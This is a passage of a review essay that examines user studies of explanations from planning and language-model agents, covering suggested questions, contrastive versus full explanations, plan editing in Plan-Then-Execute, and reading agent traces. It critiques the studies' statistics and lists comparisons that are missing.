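That is strong evidence that people will use suggestions, but not that they need them, because no group used the language model without suggestions. People may have clicked them because it was quicker than typing. Suggestions also influence what users learn. This group asked whether a goal was possible far more often than they asked why it was missing or how to achieve it, probably because the software kept suggesting that question. If the suggestions never mention a risk, many users may not ask about it.

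Typed questions can also be misinterpreted. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the 9 mistakes in their sample of 100 questions usually led the user to ask for clarification. This made the conversation longer but gave the user a chance to correct the mistake.

The participants in Krarup and colleagues' study had no such trouble and asked about 11 questions each. But they knew the rules, and the purpose of the study was for them to ask questions. Designers can use the result to decide which questions to support, but it can't show how often people would ask them at work or whether the answers would help.

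In a second study, 20 people used Krarup and colleagues' software to understand the warehouse plan. They mostly asked what would happen if they added or removed an action. Half saw each new plan beside the original with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw the two plans without highlighting.

| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
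| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Krarup and colleagues report a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of about 0.0000001 for the difference in satisfaction. With 20 people, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003, so they probably treated each person's several ratings as independent. The difference still looks real, but the study measured only satisfaction, not whether the highlighting helped people understand the plan or choose a better one. Some participants still wanted to know why the planner made its choices.

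### Short answers, full answers and none

Longer answers can make an agent look worse, even though they contain more information. Winikoff randomly assigned people to receive full explanations, shorter contrastive ones, or none. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. For each, they rated their trust in the system and judged whether it had done the right thing. Those who received explanations also rated the quality of the explanations and how well they understood the system.

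Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People who received no explanation were in between, at 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, but didn't differ significantly from either group. Elsewhere, the paper reports the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but they are the lowest in either case.

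At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The groups' ratings of explanation quality didn't differ significantly in any situation.

The most surprising result concerns the drone that flies off to charge instead of guiding a first responder. People who received full explanations were less confident that the drone had acted correctly than people who received none, even though people preferred the full explanation when they compared the two. The same happened when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula.

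Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce confidence if they are too long or complex. That is plausible for the spatula explanation, in which the robot gives four reasons for an unremarkable action. The drone's answer may instead draw attention to what seems wrong, because it cites the goal of supporting rescue operations while the drone is flying away from the person it agreed to guide.

Winikoff treats the increase in trust as a benefit because the systems deserve trust. None of the six situations shows an agent making a mistake, so we can't tell from the study whether contrastive explanations help people recognise a reliable agent or make any agent seem reliable. A short answer could increase trust by leaving out a reason the user would have questioned.

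Some of the evidence is also weak. Contrastive explanations improved felt understanding in only one of the six situations, with a p-value of 0.04. If they had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one result like that about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. This may have removed careless answers, but it also means that the sample was selected partly by people's answers about trust, one of the main outcomes.

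### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Language-model agents can show users a plan and let them correct it before carrying it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps, using an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, the agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action.

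The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan, and the other two had to accept it. In each pair, one group could approve or correct every action, and the other let the agent act alone. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| User must accept the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

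None of these overall differences was statistically significant. People with both kinds of control took long enough that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected half-hour. Taking part in either stage increased some aspects of mental workload and lowered people's confidence in that stage. The lower confidence didn't make people better at telling good results from bad ones, although it could have been an improvement, given that about half the tasks failed.

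The averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan puts both transactions in one step, but the agent takes only one action per step, so it leaves one out. The task always failed when people couldn't edit the plan and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could.

Letting people edit the agent's plan lowered its success rate when the plan was already correct. In an alarm-setting task, the agent acting alone succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% of the time after people had the chance to edit it.

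Checking each action helped most on a task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Most people still ended up with the wrong trip, even though they had the request and could correct the agent's choice.

A good plan gives only limited assurance of a correct result. In 235 of 717 cases with a perfect final plan, the agent still got the wrong result, mostly because it filled in incorrect details or failed to produce a valid action.

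### Trusting a plan that looks right

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Depending on the group, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated for the three tasks whose original plans were correct, but only 3% to 27% for the three with flawed plans. People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, and He and colleagues think the clear, orderly plans misled people.

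This measure overstates the problem in some cases and misses it in others. Trusting the original plan for paying the credit card bill counted as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, but the agent acting alone still got the right result 78% of the time. Trusting the original plan for the trip counted as correct because the plan was perfect, but the agent acting alone nearly always failed. The scores measure whether people agreed with the researchers' rating of the plan, not whether they predicted the outcome.

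People's judgements of the finished work are better evidence of over-reliance. When the agent used the original plan for the currency task and no one checked its actions, the result was always wrong, yet 52% of people trusted it.

Every group saw a plan, so the study compares editing a plan with only reading it, and can't show whether seeing a plan is better than not seeing one. Agents also write much better plans now, so if people still edit as these participants did, they will spoil good plans more often and repair bad ones less often. The remaining errors could also be harder to notice, but a study of GPT-3.5-turbo can't show that.

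### Checking the work afterwards

Users can also read the trace, the part of the trajectory that an agent displays as its reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In one, people used a new interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

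Finding the same errors in less time is a benefit, but the extra confidence is a drawback because someone who is surer of a wrong verdict has less reason to check it again. The researchers also found that people's criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed over time, so an interface that lists the requirements at the start may miss what the user cares about by the end.

The layered interfaces described earlier also showed warnings about suspicious steps. These warnings may improve accuracy more than a better account of the whole process would, but no one has compared the two directly.

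Outside experiments, people may not read the trace closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several studies of how people use traces. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. In interviews, 17 developers said they checked samples and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. A comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents found that the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them.

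These findings suggest that an explanation may work less well in daily use than in a study. A study participant with 15 minutes, one task and a cash bonus has more reason to read carefully than a developer who has already approved 30 changes that day.

### Differences between tasks and users

Explanations seem to improve decisions most clearly when they give users a fact they lack and can act on immediately. In the family afternoon, people couldn't easily work out which activities clashed, but once they knew, they could drop one. In the currency task, users needed to know that the agent would carry out only one action from a step. The tutorial had covered this rule, but the plan didn't show that one of the two transactions would be skipped.

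Changes in presentation have affected ratings and speed more often than decisions. Conversation, highlighted differences and a clearer trace all made people more satisfied or more confident, but were not shown to improve their decisions. The 108-person study of capability descriptions partly fits this pattern, since its clearest result was that people answered faster. However, each of these studies used a different task, and few measured all five outcomes.

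Most of the participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake. Fouilhé and colleagues suspect that domain experts would ask more complex questions and benefit more from conversation, but they tested only lay users. In He and colleagues' study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging finished results (a correlation of −0.20), as were people who generally tended to trust such systems (−0.17).

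Several comparisons are missing from these studies:

- **No explanation, templates and conversation in the same study.** This would show how much conversation adds to the benefit of having explanations at all. A fourth group could use the language model without suggested questions.
- **Good and bad behaviour with the same style of explanation.** Warranted trust should rise when the agent acts well and fall when it makes a mistake.
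- **True and false reasons that sound equally sensible.** None of these studies measured how much a false reason damages people's later decisions.
- **Reading an explanation and checking the result for the same length of time.** An explanation may improve accuracy over doing nothing but still be a worse use of five minutes than opening the file the agent produced.
- **The first week and the tenth.** People might learn which answers to rely on, or they might stop reading them.
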